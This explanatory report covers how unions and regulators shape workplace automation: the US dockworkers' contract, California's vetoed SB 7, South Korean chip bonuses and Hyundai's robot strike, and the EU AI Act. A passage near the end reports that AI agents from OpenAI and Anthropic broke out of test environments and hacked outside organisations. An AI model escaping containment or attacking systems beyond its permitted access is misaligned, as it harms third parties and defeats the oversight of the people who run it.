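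The contract, published by USMX (2025), raises the top hourly rate from $39 to $63 over six years, an increase of 62 percent. The first $6 of the raise took effect immediately. New workers start at $27 an hour, or $30 from October 2026. They need four years of service to reach the top rate.

Employers may not build fully automated terminals, use equipment "devoid of human interaction", or load or unload ships with remotely operated cranes. A separate clause forbids using automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical functions, such as recording which containers enter and leave. A clerk must check every movement at the gate by eye as it happens, not later from a recording.

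For other new technology, the employer must follow a procedure before it buys anything:

1. It notifies the union in writing, explaining what the equipment does, how many people it needs and what new work it creates.
2. The local union and the employer have 120 days to agree.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from both sides has 30 days to settle the open points.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

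A disputed system could therefore take seven months plus the length of the hearing. As in Germany, neither side can block an agreement forever. But the dockworkers are involved before the purchase, which is earlier than most councils in the Weizenbaum survey.

The union can also have an outsider chosen by both sides audit any system after it is introduced. A terminal that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. Neither Hollywood contract has such an automatic daily fine in its AI rules.

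The staffing guarantee covers the large cranes that stack containers in the yard. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes such cranes at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, which make some movements by themselves while workers guide the others by video, so one person can handle several cranes. For newly installed cranes, the contract requires one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. If a terminal buys ten cranes that three people could run, it needs ten operators at those times. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing, and when a terminal is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number of operators.

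This rule removes much of the wage saving but leaves other benefits, such as stacking more containers on the same land. A terminal will therefore buy the cranes if it needs the space but has less reason to buy them only to cut staff, so the rule discourages "so-so" technology, in the terms of the German robot research.

Dockworkers also share in the gains from an older technology in an unusual way. Containers eliminated much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo, and since 1960 employers have paid a "container royalty" in return. Two of these royalties, of $1 a ton each, supplement wages. If a port handled 10 million tons that qualified for the full rate and had 2,000 eligible workers, each would receive about $10,000 a year before expenses. Because the royalties are paid by the ton, they continue even when each ton needs fewer hours of work. Employers had been keeping half of the royalties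 above a tonnage limit, and the new contract returns that half to the workers.

### Do the limits make ports less efficient?

Port operators argue that American ports have fallen behind more automated foreign rivals (Fortune, 2025). Employers also argue that ports need modern technology to become more efficient and handle more cargo (Schuler, *Done Deal*, 2025). The rule on gate clerks gives this argument some force, because it preserves a task mainly so that a person can do it.

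The best available cost figure is for pay rather than automation. An executive at one terminal company told the Journal of Commerce that the wage deal would add $170 in labour costs per container. If other operators faced the same increase, it would total roughly $3.2 billion a year across about 19 million containers. The same article includes the reply that the goods passing through these ports are worth trillions, which would make the increase a fraction of one percent of their value. But the executive noted that many containers leave the country empty and earn the shipping line little or nothing.

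The union's main reply is that automation eliminates jobs, a view Trump supported. In December 2024 he wrote that the money saved was "nowhere near" the harm to American workers, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. He gave no figures, and neither the $170 estimate nor the value of the cargo shows how much faster or cheaper the ports would be without the limits. The contract does allow some labour-saving equipment. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had.

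### Why so few workers can copy them

A strike at the ports stops goods that thousands of companies are waiting for, and carriers can't easily reroute ships if the whole coast is closed. Even three days cost employers a lot, and a shipping boom had left them with plenty of cash. President Biden also declined to use his legal power to intervene.

Employers in both industries bargain through associations. A studio that accepts limits on AI therefore knows that its main rivals have accepted them too, much as German firms know that their rivals are bound by the same industry-wide wage agreement. The dockworkers' contract covers new terminals and stops employers from moving the work to a subsidiary without union labour. In these two industries, the United States has some of the coordination that Hall and Soskice associate with Germany, but it depends on the strength of particular unions rather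 than on a general law.

Federal labour law is the same on both coasts, but how far a port can automate depends heavily on its union contract. At the Californian port of Long Beach, autonomous cranes and trucks operate under a contract with a different dockworkers' union from the one on the East Coast.

Unions can also lose leverage. In 2026 the writers settled without a strike, while film and television production was shrinking and their health fund was running short of money. Most of their minimum rates will rise by about 11 percent over four years, compared with about 13 percent for actors. Dockworkers' top rate rises by an average of 8 percent a year. AI could weaken strikes further if it can do the strikers' work. Labor Notes argues that port employers want automation partly for this reason.

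The 24,000 dockworkers make up about one in 5,000 private-sector employees. Only 4,738 people voted on the writers' 2026 contract, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). A clerk at a nonunion insurance company doesn't have the dockworkers' power to close a port, and her employer may be able to replace her with software or send her work abroad.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

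In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have covered workers whether or not they had a union. Employers would have had to give 30 days' written notice before using an automated system for decisions on matters such as pay, schedules or discipline. They could not have dismissed or disciplined someone on the basis of the system alone. If they relied mainly on its output, a person would have had to review the decision and look at other evidence. Workers could also have asked for the personal data used in such a decision.

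Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the restrictions were too broad and that the notices would apply to even the most harmless tools. He added that new state privacy rules would already address some of the same issues. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill as a burden on employers. The state's labour federation, which sponsored the bill, argued that a person should decide who loses a job.

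SB 7 resembled European data protection law more than codetermination. It would have given individuals information and a human reviewer, but no collective say over which systems a company buys. It would also have let an employer replace the insurance clerk with AI, as long as a manager made the decision.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill regulating AI in the workplace, according to a news item of 2 October 2026 on the labour law blog that published Sachs's article. In Illinois, employers have had to tell workers since January 2026 when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate.

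## Profit sharing and robots at Samsung, SK hynix and Hyundai in South Korea

South Korean unions usually bargain with one company at a time, not through industry-wide contracts like those that cover American film studios and ports. In 2026 this gave some unions a very large share of the gains from the AI boom. Staff at the chipmakers SK hynix and Samsung Electronics got bonuses worth hundreds of millions of won per person (100 million won is about $72,000). Workers at the carmaker Hyundai Motor went on strike partly over humanoid robots, and got a promise of information and some new hiring.

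Samsung's and SK hynix's profits came from selling memory for AI data centres, so their disputes were about how to divide a windfall. Hyundai's dispute was also about how the company brings AI into its own factories.

### Bargaining inside one company

Hall and Soskice call South Korea a group-based economy. Families control large business groups such as Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and each group has companies in many industries. The Hyundai union negotiates its own pay deal, even though it is formally a branch of the national metalworkers' union.

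Employers find it hard to dismiss regular staff. In The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, calls the new bonuses almost a "free option" because workers keep their jobs in a slump and share the profits in a boom. People at subcontractors and small firms generally have lower pay and less job security, and few belong to a union. The call centre agents who nearly lost their jobs when KB Bank dropped two contractors were among these workers.

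A Korean profit bonus goes only to the own employees of the company that earned the profit, whereas industry-wide agreements in Germany narrow pay gaps between companies.

When a company has several unions, Korean law normally requires them to negotiate through one representative, such as the majority union or a joint team. The representative must treat the members of all the unions fairly. An employer may instead agree to separate talks, as SK hynix did. At Samsung, a joint team negotiated for both chip workers and phone workers, and the phone workers soon accused it of neglecting them.

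### Ten percent of SK hynix's profit

In 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit, its earnings before interest and tax, into a bonus pool every year for ten years. The agreement set no cap on the payments. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, gives a forecast of 250 trillion won for operating profit in 2026 and a workforce of about 35,000:

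average bonus = 0.10 × 250 trillion won / 35,000 ≈ 714 million won

Press reports round this to 700 million won, or about $512,000. The figure is a pre-tax average that depends on the forecast, and individual payments will differ. If operating profit fell to 25 trillion won, the average bonus would be about 71 million won, and in a year with a loss there would be no bonus pool.

The 2026 dispute left the 10 percent unchanged. Management had promised cash but now wanted to pay up to 70 percent of the bonus in company shares. The unions objected that this broke a year-old agreement and exposed their members to swings in the share price. Their concern about the price was reasonable, because it fell from 2.919 million won on 22 June to 1.5 million on 19 August. Someone who had received 420 million won in shares at the June price would have held shares worth about 216 million won eight weeks later.

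On 20 August the two sides agreed on 60 percent in shares. To reduce the risk, the company would calculate the number of shares from the lowest of the closing prices on three reference dates. Employees could sell two-thirds of the shares in the year of payment and would receive the rest later.

The union for technicians and office staff accepted the deal, but the two production workers' unions rejected it by 7,535 votes to 7,510. The chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, then assured staff that they would get the money in cash if shareholders rejected the share purchases, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "성과급 10% 약속…주총 부결돼도 현금 지급"*. The company also held about 60 briefings before the second vote.

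| | First deal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, on a bonus of 700 million won | 280 million (40%) | 350 million (50%) |
| Shares | 420 million (60%) | 350 million (50%) |
| Production workers' vote | 25 August, 49.92% in favour | 16 September, 57.08% in favour |

The rejection therefore moved about 70 million won per person from shares to cash. Nam (2026) expects office staff to get the same split, although their union had already accepted less cash (*SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). The agreement also lets the company defer up to 3 percent of wages when it makes a loss, which slightly weakens the "free option".

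The deal ended the year's negotiations, but resentment over the broken promise remained. Employees who want the whole bonus in cash had founded a fourth union in August, and by mid-September it had about 3,400 members.

### Samsung's two divisions

In the first half of 2026, Samsung Electronics' chip division earned an operating profit of 142.9 trillion won, while its device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, earned 2.1 trillion (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*).

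Samsung's management reached a tentative deal with the unions on 20 May, under threat of a general strike. Choi Seung-ho, the leader of the largest union, suspended the strike that evening, as 김 (2026) reports in *최승호 삼성전자 초기업노조위원장 "총파업 유보…노사관계 안정화 최선"*. The deal created a special bonus for the chip division, funded by 10.5 percent of the division's results and paid in Samsung shares. If "results" means roughly operating profit, the first half alone would add about 15 trillion won to the bonus pool.

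Industry estimates put a chip worker's bonus at up to 600 million won, while device workers received shares worth about 6 million won.

Samsung argues that rewards should follow each division's performance. Device workers reply that they cannot control how the company divides its business, and that high memory prices raise their division's costs. If the price of the memory in a Samsung phone rose from 50,000 to 100,000 won, the chip division would earn 50,000 won more and the device division 50,000 won less, so Samsung as a whole would gain nothing on that phone. But 10.5 percent of the extra chip profit, or 5,250 won, would go into the chip workers' pool.

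Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, says the device division helped sustain the chip business through its loss-making years. He thinks Samsung should eventually merge the two pay systems. A merged system would be fairer to device workers, but it would also weaken the reward for chip workers whose product is in demand, and some of them could move to SK hynix.

Many device workers left the largest union after the deal. The union lost about 18,000 members and, on 4 June, its status as the majority union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Two rivals each grew to more than 20,000 members, including Donghaeng, which consists mostly of device workers. About 7,000 people joined Donghaeng's rally outside the Suwon plant on 16 July, where a man who had worked for Samsung for 37 years said he felt the talks had negated his whole career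 (황, 2026, *"37년 헌신이 부정당했다"⋯삼성전자 수원사업장 뒤덮은 7000명의 검은 물결*). Donghaeng demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each device worker, which would cost more than 12 trillion won.

### Can the device workers undo the deal?

Donghaeng asked the Suwon District Court to suspend the agreement and lost on 23 June, as 권 (2026) reports in *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*. The union had left the joint negotiating team, and the court doubted that it still had the rights of a participating union when members voted on the deal.

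In August the union complained to the regional labour commission that the negotiators had breached their duty to represent everyone fairly. A ruling in the union's favour could lead to a correction of the agreement or reopen the talks, according to *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다* (강, 2026).

A second challenge began in December. The National Samsung Electronics Union, which had members in both divisions, voted to reject the chip bonus and seek an injunction before Samsung pays it in early 2027. More than 96 percent of voters agreed, on a turnout of 55 percent. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*, explains that this union sees a better chance in court than Donghaeng had because it stayed on the joint team and took part in the vote. Its participation could equally count against it. The largest union replies that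 the National Union's own negotiators helped to conclude the agreement, and that it later asked Samsung to carry it out.

Negotiations for 2027 have already started at Samsung Electronics, and the largest union intends to bargain alone. In November, employees filed papers to form a sixth and a seventh union (류 (2026), in *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*). Bargaining has thus produced a divide like the one Thelen describes between protected and unprotected workers, except that both groups here have secure jobs at the same firm.

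Union pressure seems to have affected at least the size of one chip bonus and the form of the other. Samsung agreed to its bonus under threat of a strike, and SK hynix improved its terms only after losing a vote. But unions may not be the only reason for the bonuses. Engineers who can make advanced memory are scarce, and American technology companies without unions also pay valued staff in shares.

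### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that develops the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then at other factories. Unlike the fenced robots in the German studies, a humanoid robot can in principle take over many different tasks on a line built for people.

The union asked for guaranteed jobs and working conditions when AI arrives. It said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement" and demanded a right of consent before the company invested in new technology or new models. That right would have gone further than German codetermination, under which a conciliation board can overrule a works council. The union also wanted a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, higher basic pay and a later retirement age, so robots were only one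 cause of the strikes that followed.

Reports of the June strike vote differ. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, writes that 92 percent of the union's 39,668 members backed a strike, while Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, puts support at more than 86 percent of all members. The two figures would be consistent if about 94 percent of members voted and 92 percent of those voters backed a strike.

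Partial strikes began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each member stopped work for 60 hours in total. Because the factories run two shifts, production lines lost about 120 hours.

Estimates of the lost sales range from more than 1 trillion won, in Lee (2026), *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, to more than 2.3 trillion won, in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The higher figure is more plausible. The strikes reduced output by about 55,200 cars, so the higher figure implies 42 million won per car and the lower one only 18 million. The lower estimate may count 60 strike hours instead of 120. At the Yonhap news agency's estimate of 18.7 billion won an hour, 60 hours cost 1.1 trillion won and 120 hours cost 2.2 trillion.

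### What Hyundai's workers got

The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) confirms that union members ratified it on 31 August, with 19,183 of 31,166 voters (61.55 percent) in favour. It puts the membership at 39,638, so The Korea Times' figure of 400,000 is evidently a tenfold error.

| What the union wanted | What the deal provides |
|---|---|
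| Consent before robots enter a factory | Information on new projects and a joint response to changes in the industry |
| Guaranteed jobs when AI arrives | 500 new production workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| A bonus of 30 percent of net profit | 400 percent of monthly basic pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |
| Later retirement | Retirement at 65 if parliament changes the law |

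The whole package is worth about 40 million won per member, roughly a seventeenth of the average bonus at SK hynix. Hyundai was also less able to pay, because its operating profit had fallen 31 percent in the first quarter, partly because of American tariffs. The company did agree to drop ten damages claims against the union.

On robots, the Hyundai union got less than German works councils already have by law, because the councils can delay some systems as well as demand information. The union can still strike when its next agreement is due, but neither the deal nor South Korea's AI Basic Act, which mainly concerns the safety and transparency of AI systems, gives it the right to stop Atlas.

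권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe Hyundai's hiring of 500 production workers as a trade that gives workers job security and the company room to automate. The new jobs help outsiders, whereas German plants with works councils hired fewer people when they adopted robots. But the 500 hires equal only 1.3 percent of the union's membership, and they will fill gaps on the production lines. The published terms set no minimum size for the workforce, so Hyundai could hire all 500 and still employ fewer people as older workers retire.

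### Why the first robots go to Georgia

Hyundai's Georgia plant opened in 2024 without a union, and the Korean union doesn't represent its workers, so Hyundai can test Atlas there without negotiating with them.

Hyundai's decision to introduce Atlas in Georgia first weakens its Korean union, whether or not that was the aim. The Georgia plant is new, and American tariffs give the company other reasons to invest there. But by the time Hyundai proposes Atlas for its main factory complex in Ulsan, it will know which tasks the robot can do and at what cost. It may also be able to threaten to build more cars in Georgia if the union refuses. An agreement with one company's Korean workforce gives workers little control over a technology that the company can introduce abroad first.

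### Objections from shareholders and employers

Some shareholders regard the chip bonuses as their money. Individual investors have sued Kwak, arguing that SK hynix should not pay bonuses linked to operating profit without shareholders' approval. In July a shareholder group also filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of both chipmakers and the labour minister, whom it accuses of abuse of power and coercion. The group says bonuses are not a subject for collective bargaining, according to 이데일리's *뿔난 주주단체, 노동장관·삼전닉스 대표 고발…"성과급 협상 위법"* (2026).

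Wages also reduce profits, and companies set them without asking shareholders. Promising workers a fixed share of profit for ten years is different because it binds later managers, even if the company then needs the money for new factories. But so far the bonuses haven't left SK hynix short of money. 서울신문's *54조원 투자·주주환원 확대·성과급 갈등…SK하이닉스 'AI 호황 과실' 배분 시험대* (2026) reports that the company is investing 54.3 trillion won in new capacity. In August, SK hynix also announced a share buyback of $28.6 billion (about 40 trillion won), which is more than the entire bonus pool.

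Employers worry more that unions at other companies will make similar demands. Workers at the internet company Kakao went on strike for the first time in June, demanding up to 15 percent of operating profit. Unions at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telecommunications company LG Uplus want at least 30 percent. Few of these companies profit from AI as the chipmakers do, so the same percentage could take money they need to stay competitive.

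The idea has also spread abroad. The American chipmaker Micron offered its staff in Taiwan a one-off bonus of up to 43 million won. But their union cites the Korean agreements and wants 15 percent of the company's worldwide operating profit every year (권 and 황, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*).

Business groups also blame the "Yellow Envelope" legal amendment for encouraging strikes. The amendment, in force since March 2026, widened the range of management decisions over which unions may strike and limited companies' claims for damages. Opposition politicians want to restrict bargaining to working conditions again. That might make it harder for unions to negotiate over robots before the robots change anyone's job.

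### Suppliers, subcontractors and people without work

Suppliers' workers had no part in the bonus agreements, although memory chips and cars depend on the parts and services they provide. The Hyundai strikes cost some of them money, because the company built 55,200 fewer cars and needed fewer parts. Donghaeng's demand covered only employees, although at the Suwon rally it played an old recording of Samsung's late chairman Lee Kun-hee promising to share the fruits of success with both employees and suppliers.

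The Yellow Envelope amendment now allows subcontracted workers to bargain with the client company over conditions that the company effectively controls. For example, if a chipmaker sets the shifts and safety rules for a subcontractor's cleaners, the cleaners could ask the chipmaker to negotiate over those. It is less clear that they could claim a share of the chipmaker's profits, because the subcontractor still sets their pay.

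Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, has suggested that SK hynix may have to revise its bonus system if the payments harm suppliers, shareholders or the wider industry. But smaller bonuses alone would not help suppliers. SK hynix would also have to pay them higher prices, and they would have to pass some of the money on to their staff. The first SK hynix deal also included a social contribution programme (고 (2026), in *'10년 간다던 PS, 1년 만에 수정'···SK하이닉스, 성과급 60% 주식으로(종합)*).

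Another proposal, a bill in parliament, would spread the money through local spending by allowing employers to pay wages in vouchers for local use. Samsung's largest union called for the bill's withdrawal in July, as Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics' largest union urges withdrawal of local voucher wage bill*. Vouchers could bring more customers to shops near the chip plants, but would do little for a parts maker in another province.

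Taxes spread the gains to more people, including those without work. Under the income tax brackets in force since 2023, someone with 100 million won of other taxable income would owe about 310 million won on a 700 million won bonus, including local tax. If all 35,000 employees owed that much, the government would collect nearly 11 trillion won, but it would lose roughly 7 trillion in corporate tax because companies can normally deduct bonuses. The net gain of about 4 trillion won could still pay for public services or benefits well beyond the chip industry.

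If the entire pool of 25 trillion won were shared equally among South Korea's roughly 29 million workers, each would get about 860,000 won, or some $620. The SK hynix bonuses are much larger because the company's profits are enormous and few people share them.

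## The European Union's AI Act and the positions of Germany and France

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies in all 27 member states, while Hyundai's workers could get only what their union won from one company. Those states include seven of the ten countries that Hall and Soskice classify as coordinated and one, Ireland, that they classify as liberal.

Hall and Soskice's theory predicts that coordinated economies will favour a framework law whose details industry helps to write, and that each government will resist rules that would weaken its own firms. The positions Germany and France took in 2023 and 2025–26 are two tests of the second prediction.

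### Risk classes and general-purpose models

The Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses are legal but come with strict duties. For some other systems, companies only have to disclose the use of AI, for example by telling customers they are talking to a chatbot. Most software, such as spam filters, faces no new rules.

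A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it.

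The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Developers must document each model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

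### Technical standards and the code of practice

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no maximum error rate. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies. Committees of experts draft the standards, and many of the experts work for companies in the industry concerned. Authorities presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows a published standard. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that its system complies.

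This comes close to Hall and Soskice's account of how coordinated economies regulate, and European manufacturers have worked this way for decades. But that account relies on associations that can also monitor their members and punish those that break the rules. CEN and CENELEC only write standards, and public authorities enforce the Act.

The method has also been slow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

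The missing standards later became an official reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies whose experts help write the standards can therefore benefit when the work is late. The delay need not have been deliberate, since technical standards often take years.

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the Act's duties and prove by other means that it does. The code gives developers less legal protection than a standard would, because following it creates no presumption that they comply with the Act.

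### The joint paper of November 2023

The duties for general-purpose models almost disappeared from the Act before it became law. In 2023, Parliament, the Commission and the member governments agreed on stricter rules for the most powerful of these models, then called foundation models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. In November, Italy, France and Germany rejected this plan in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

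Germany and France argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, but only the second use threatens anyone's livelihood. By this logic, the law should regulate the hiring tool rather than the model. They also objected to "un-tested norms" and wanted European developers to be able to compete globally.

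A weakness of the first argument is that every product built on a flawed model may inherit the flaw, and a small company that sells a hiring tool usually can't inspect or repair someone else's model. Without duties for the developer, the law would place the burden on the companies least able to carry it. AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

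The three governments proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules. Every developer would publish a "model card" describing the model's size, intended use, limits, and tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches to that body. Governments would consider sanctions only if developers repeatedly broke the code and didn't correct the problem.

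The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the governments' reversal to pressure from their domestic AI companies. The two most important were Mistral in Paris, then only months old, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

The governments feared that the tiered plan would hurt Mistral and Aleph Alpha, even though it would have placed the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which were mostly American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big ones. A start-up that hopes to catch up with the leaders would also expect to reach the upper tier eventually.

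The episode fits the prediction that governments resist rules they think will hurt their own firms, but it fits the rest of the theory less well. Germany's government was defending a start-up in a field of radical innovation, which is not a German strength under the theory. Both governments also defended individual companies rather than an industry association, which looks more French than German.

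The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

| Question | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| What binds developers? | Codes of conduct with compulsory model cards | Legal duties, with a voluntary code that explains how to meet them |
| Do all models have the same rules? | Yes | No, models with systemic risk have extra ones |
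| Who checks? | Possibly a public body | The Commission's AI Office |
| What happens after a breach? | No sanctions at first | Fines, but only from the second year |

The three governments failed to keep the tiers and binding duties out of the Act. Some of their ideas survived in a weaker form. The technical documentation resembles a model card, and the code of practice lets developers help work out the details. Developers also had a year without fines, because the duties began in August 2025 and the fines in August 2026.

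### Delays and an exemption for machinery

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. Sweden and Czechia had for months wanted a delay, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the French digital minister said at a conference in Berlin on 18 November 2025 that France and Germany supported a one-year delay. The Commission proposed its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, the next day.

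Germany also wanted a permanent change. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the industrial fair in Hanover that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible (Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026)). Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, had asked for machinery to be exempted. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, argued that machine safety law was already strict and covered AI, so companies would have to satisfy two sets of rules (Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*).

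*EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that most governments opposed moving AI rules into the laws for individual industries. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, compares the AI Act with the machinery law point by point. The AI Act requires companies to control the data they use to train a system and to report serious incidents. The machinery law doesn't mention training data and requires only corrective action after an incident. The three governments also found it ironic that the package delayed the high-risk rules because general standards were late, when separate rules for machinery would mean starting on new standards from scratch.

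Germany still got much of what it wanted in the deal of 7 May. Parliament approved the package on 16 June, and the governments approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for the listed uses.

| What governments and industry wanted | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| A one-year delay of the high-risk rules | 16 months for listed uses such as hiring (until 2 December 2027) and 12 months for products (until 2 August 2028) |
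| An exemption for industrial AI | An exemption for machinery, with comparable rules due in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Relief for medical devices | No exemption, but the Commission may remove duties that other laws already cover |
| Less paperwork for smaller firms | Existing relief for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones |

The package, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made the Act stricter in places. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives the AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own models.

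Industry groups wanted the amendments to go further. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, complained that makers of medical devices would still have overlapping duties. *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* (Bracy) reports that another technology association, CCIA, called the delay the "bare minimum". The consumer organisation BEUC saw dangerous loopholes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argues that most of the changes are cosmetic and only bought Brussels time. That description fits the delay but not the machinery exemption, which has no end date.

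The machinery dispute supports the theory better than the 2023 paper does. Germany specialises in machine tools and engines, its engineering firms have a strong association, and the government asked for freedom in this field. But a liberal market economy with equally large machine builders might have asked for the same, and Denmark, also a coordinated economy, took the opposite side.

### Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

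Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

The first cases may involve two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, partly to find out whether the agents had hit anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources say the Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in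 December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. But it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may arise from a model's development as well as its use, so the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market.

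OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission could impose fines, and that timing may give the company another ground for appeal. The outcome also won't show whether the Commission would be as strict with Mistral, which the French government has defended.

### Hiring software and the duty to inform workers

The high-risk list covers much of the software that employers use to hire and manage staff. It includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that influence promotion and dismissal, monitor performance, or assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or character. A program that ranks applicants is subject to the high-risk rules, but one that only converts CVs into a common format could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

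Under the AI Act, an employer must inform the affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act doesn't require the employer to negotiate or to get anyone's consent.

The Act sets minimum protections for workers. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and to encourage collective agreements that do so.

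The simplification package postponed the high-risk rules, including the duty to inform workers, until December 2027. A vendor that first sells a rating system before that date can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and update cautiously, although most AI products change too quickly for that strategy to work for long.

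The package also weakened a duty on training, because companies said it was a burden, especially for small firms. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### App couriers and forklift drivers

People who find work through an app, such as delivery riders and drivers, have stronger rights under a separate law, the Platform Work Directive. Unlike the AI Act, a directive takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. Workers can demand information about the automated systems that manage them, ask a person to review important decisions, and contest those decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Only a person may decide to close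 a worker's account. On larger platforms, workers' representatives can also consult an expert at the platform's expense, much as a German works council can.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an article from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in Social Europe, describes a forklift whose AI should brake when a person steps in front of it. The AI fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver stops just in time. Without records from the system, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. The AI Act would have required such records, but machinery now falls outside its direct rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write similar requirements into machinery law. Drivers have not yet lost any protection through the exemption, because the Act's high-risk rules for products would not have applied before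 August 2027, but they could lose some if the new requirements are weaker.

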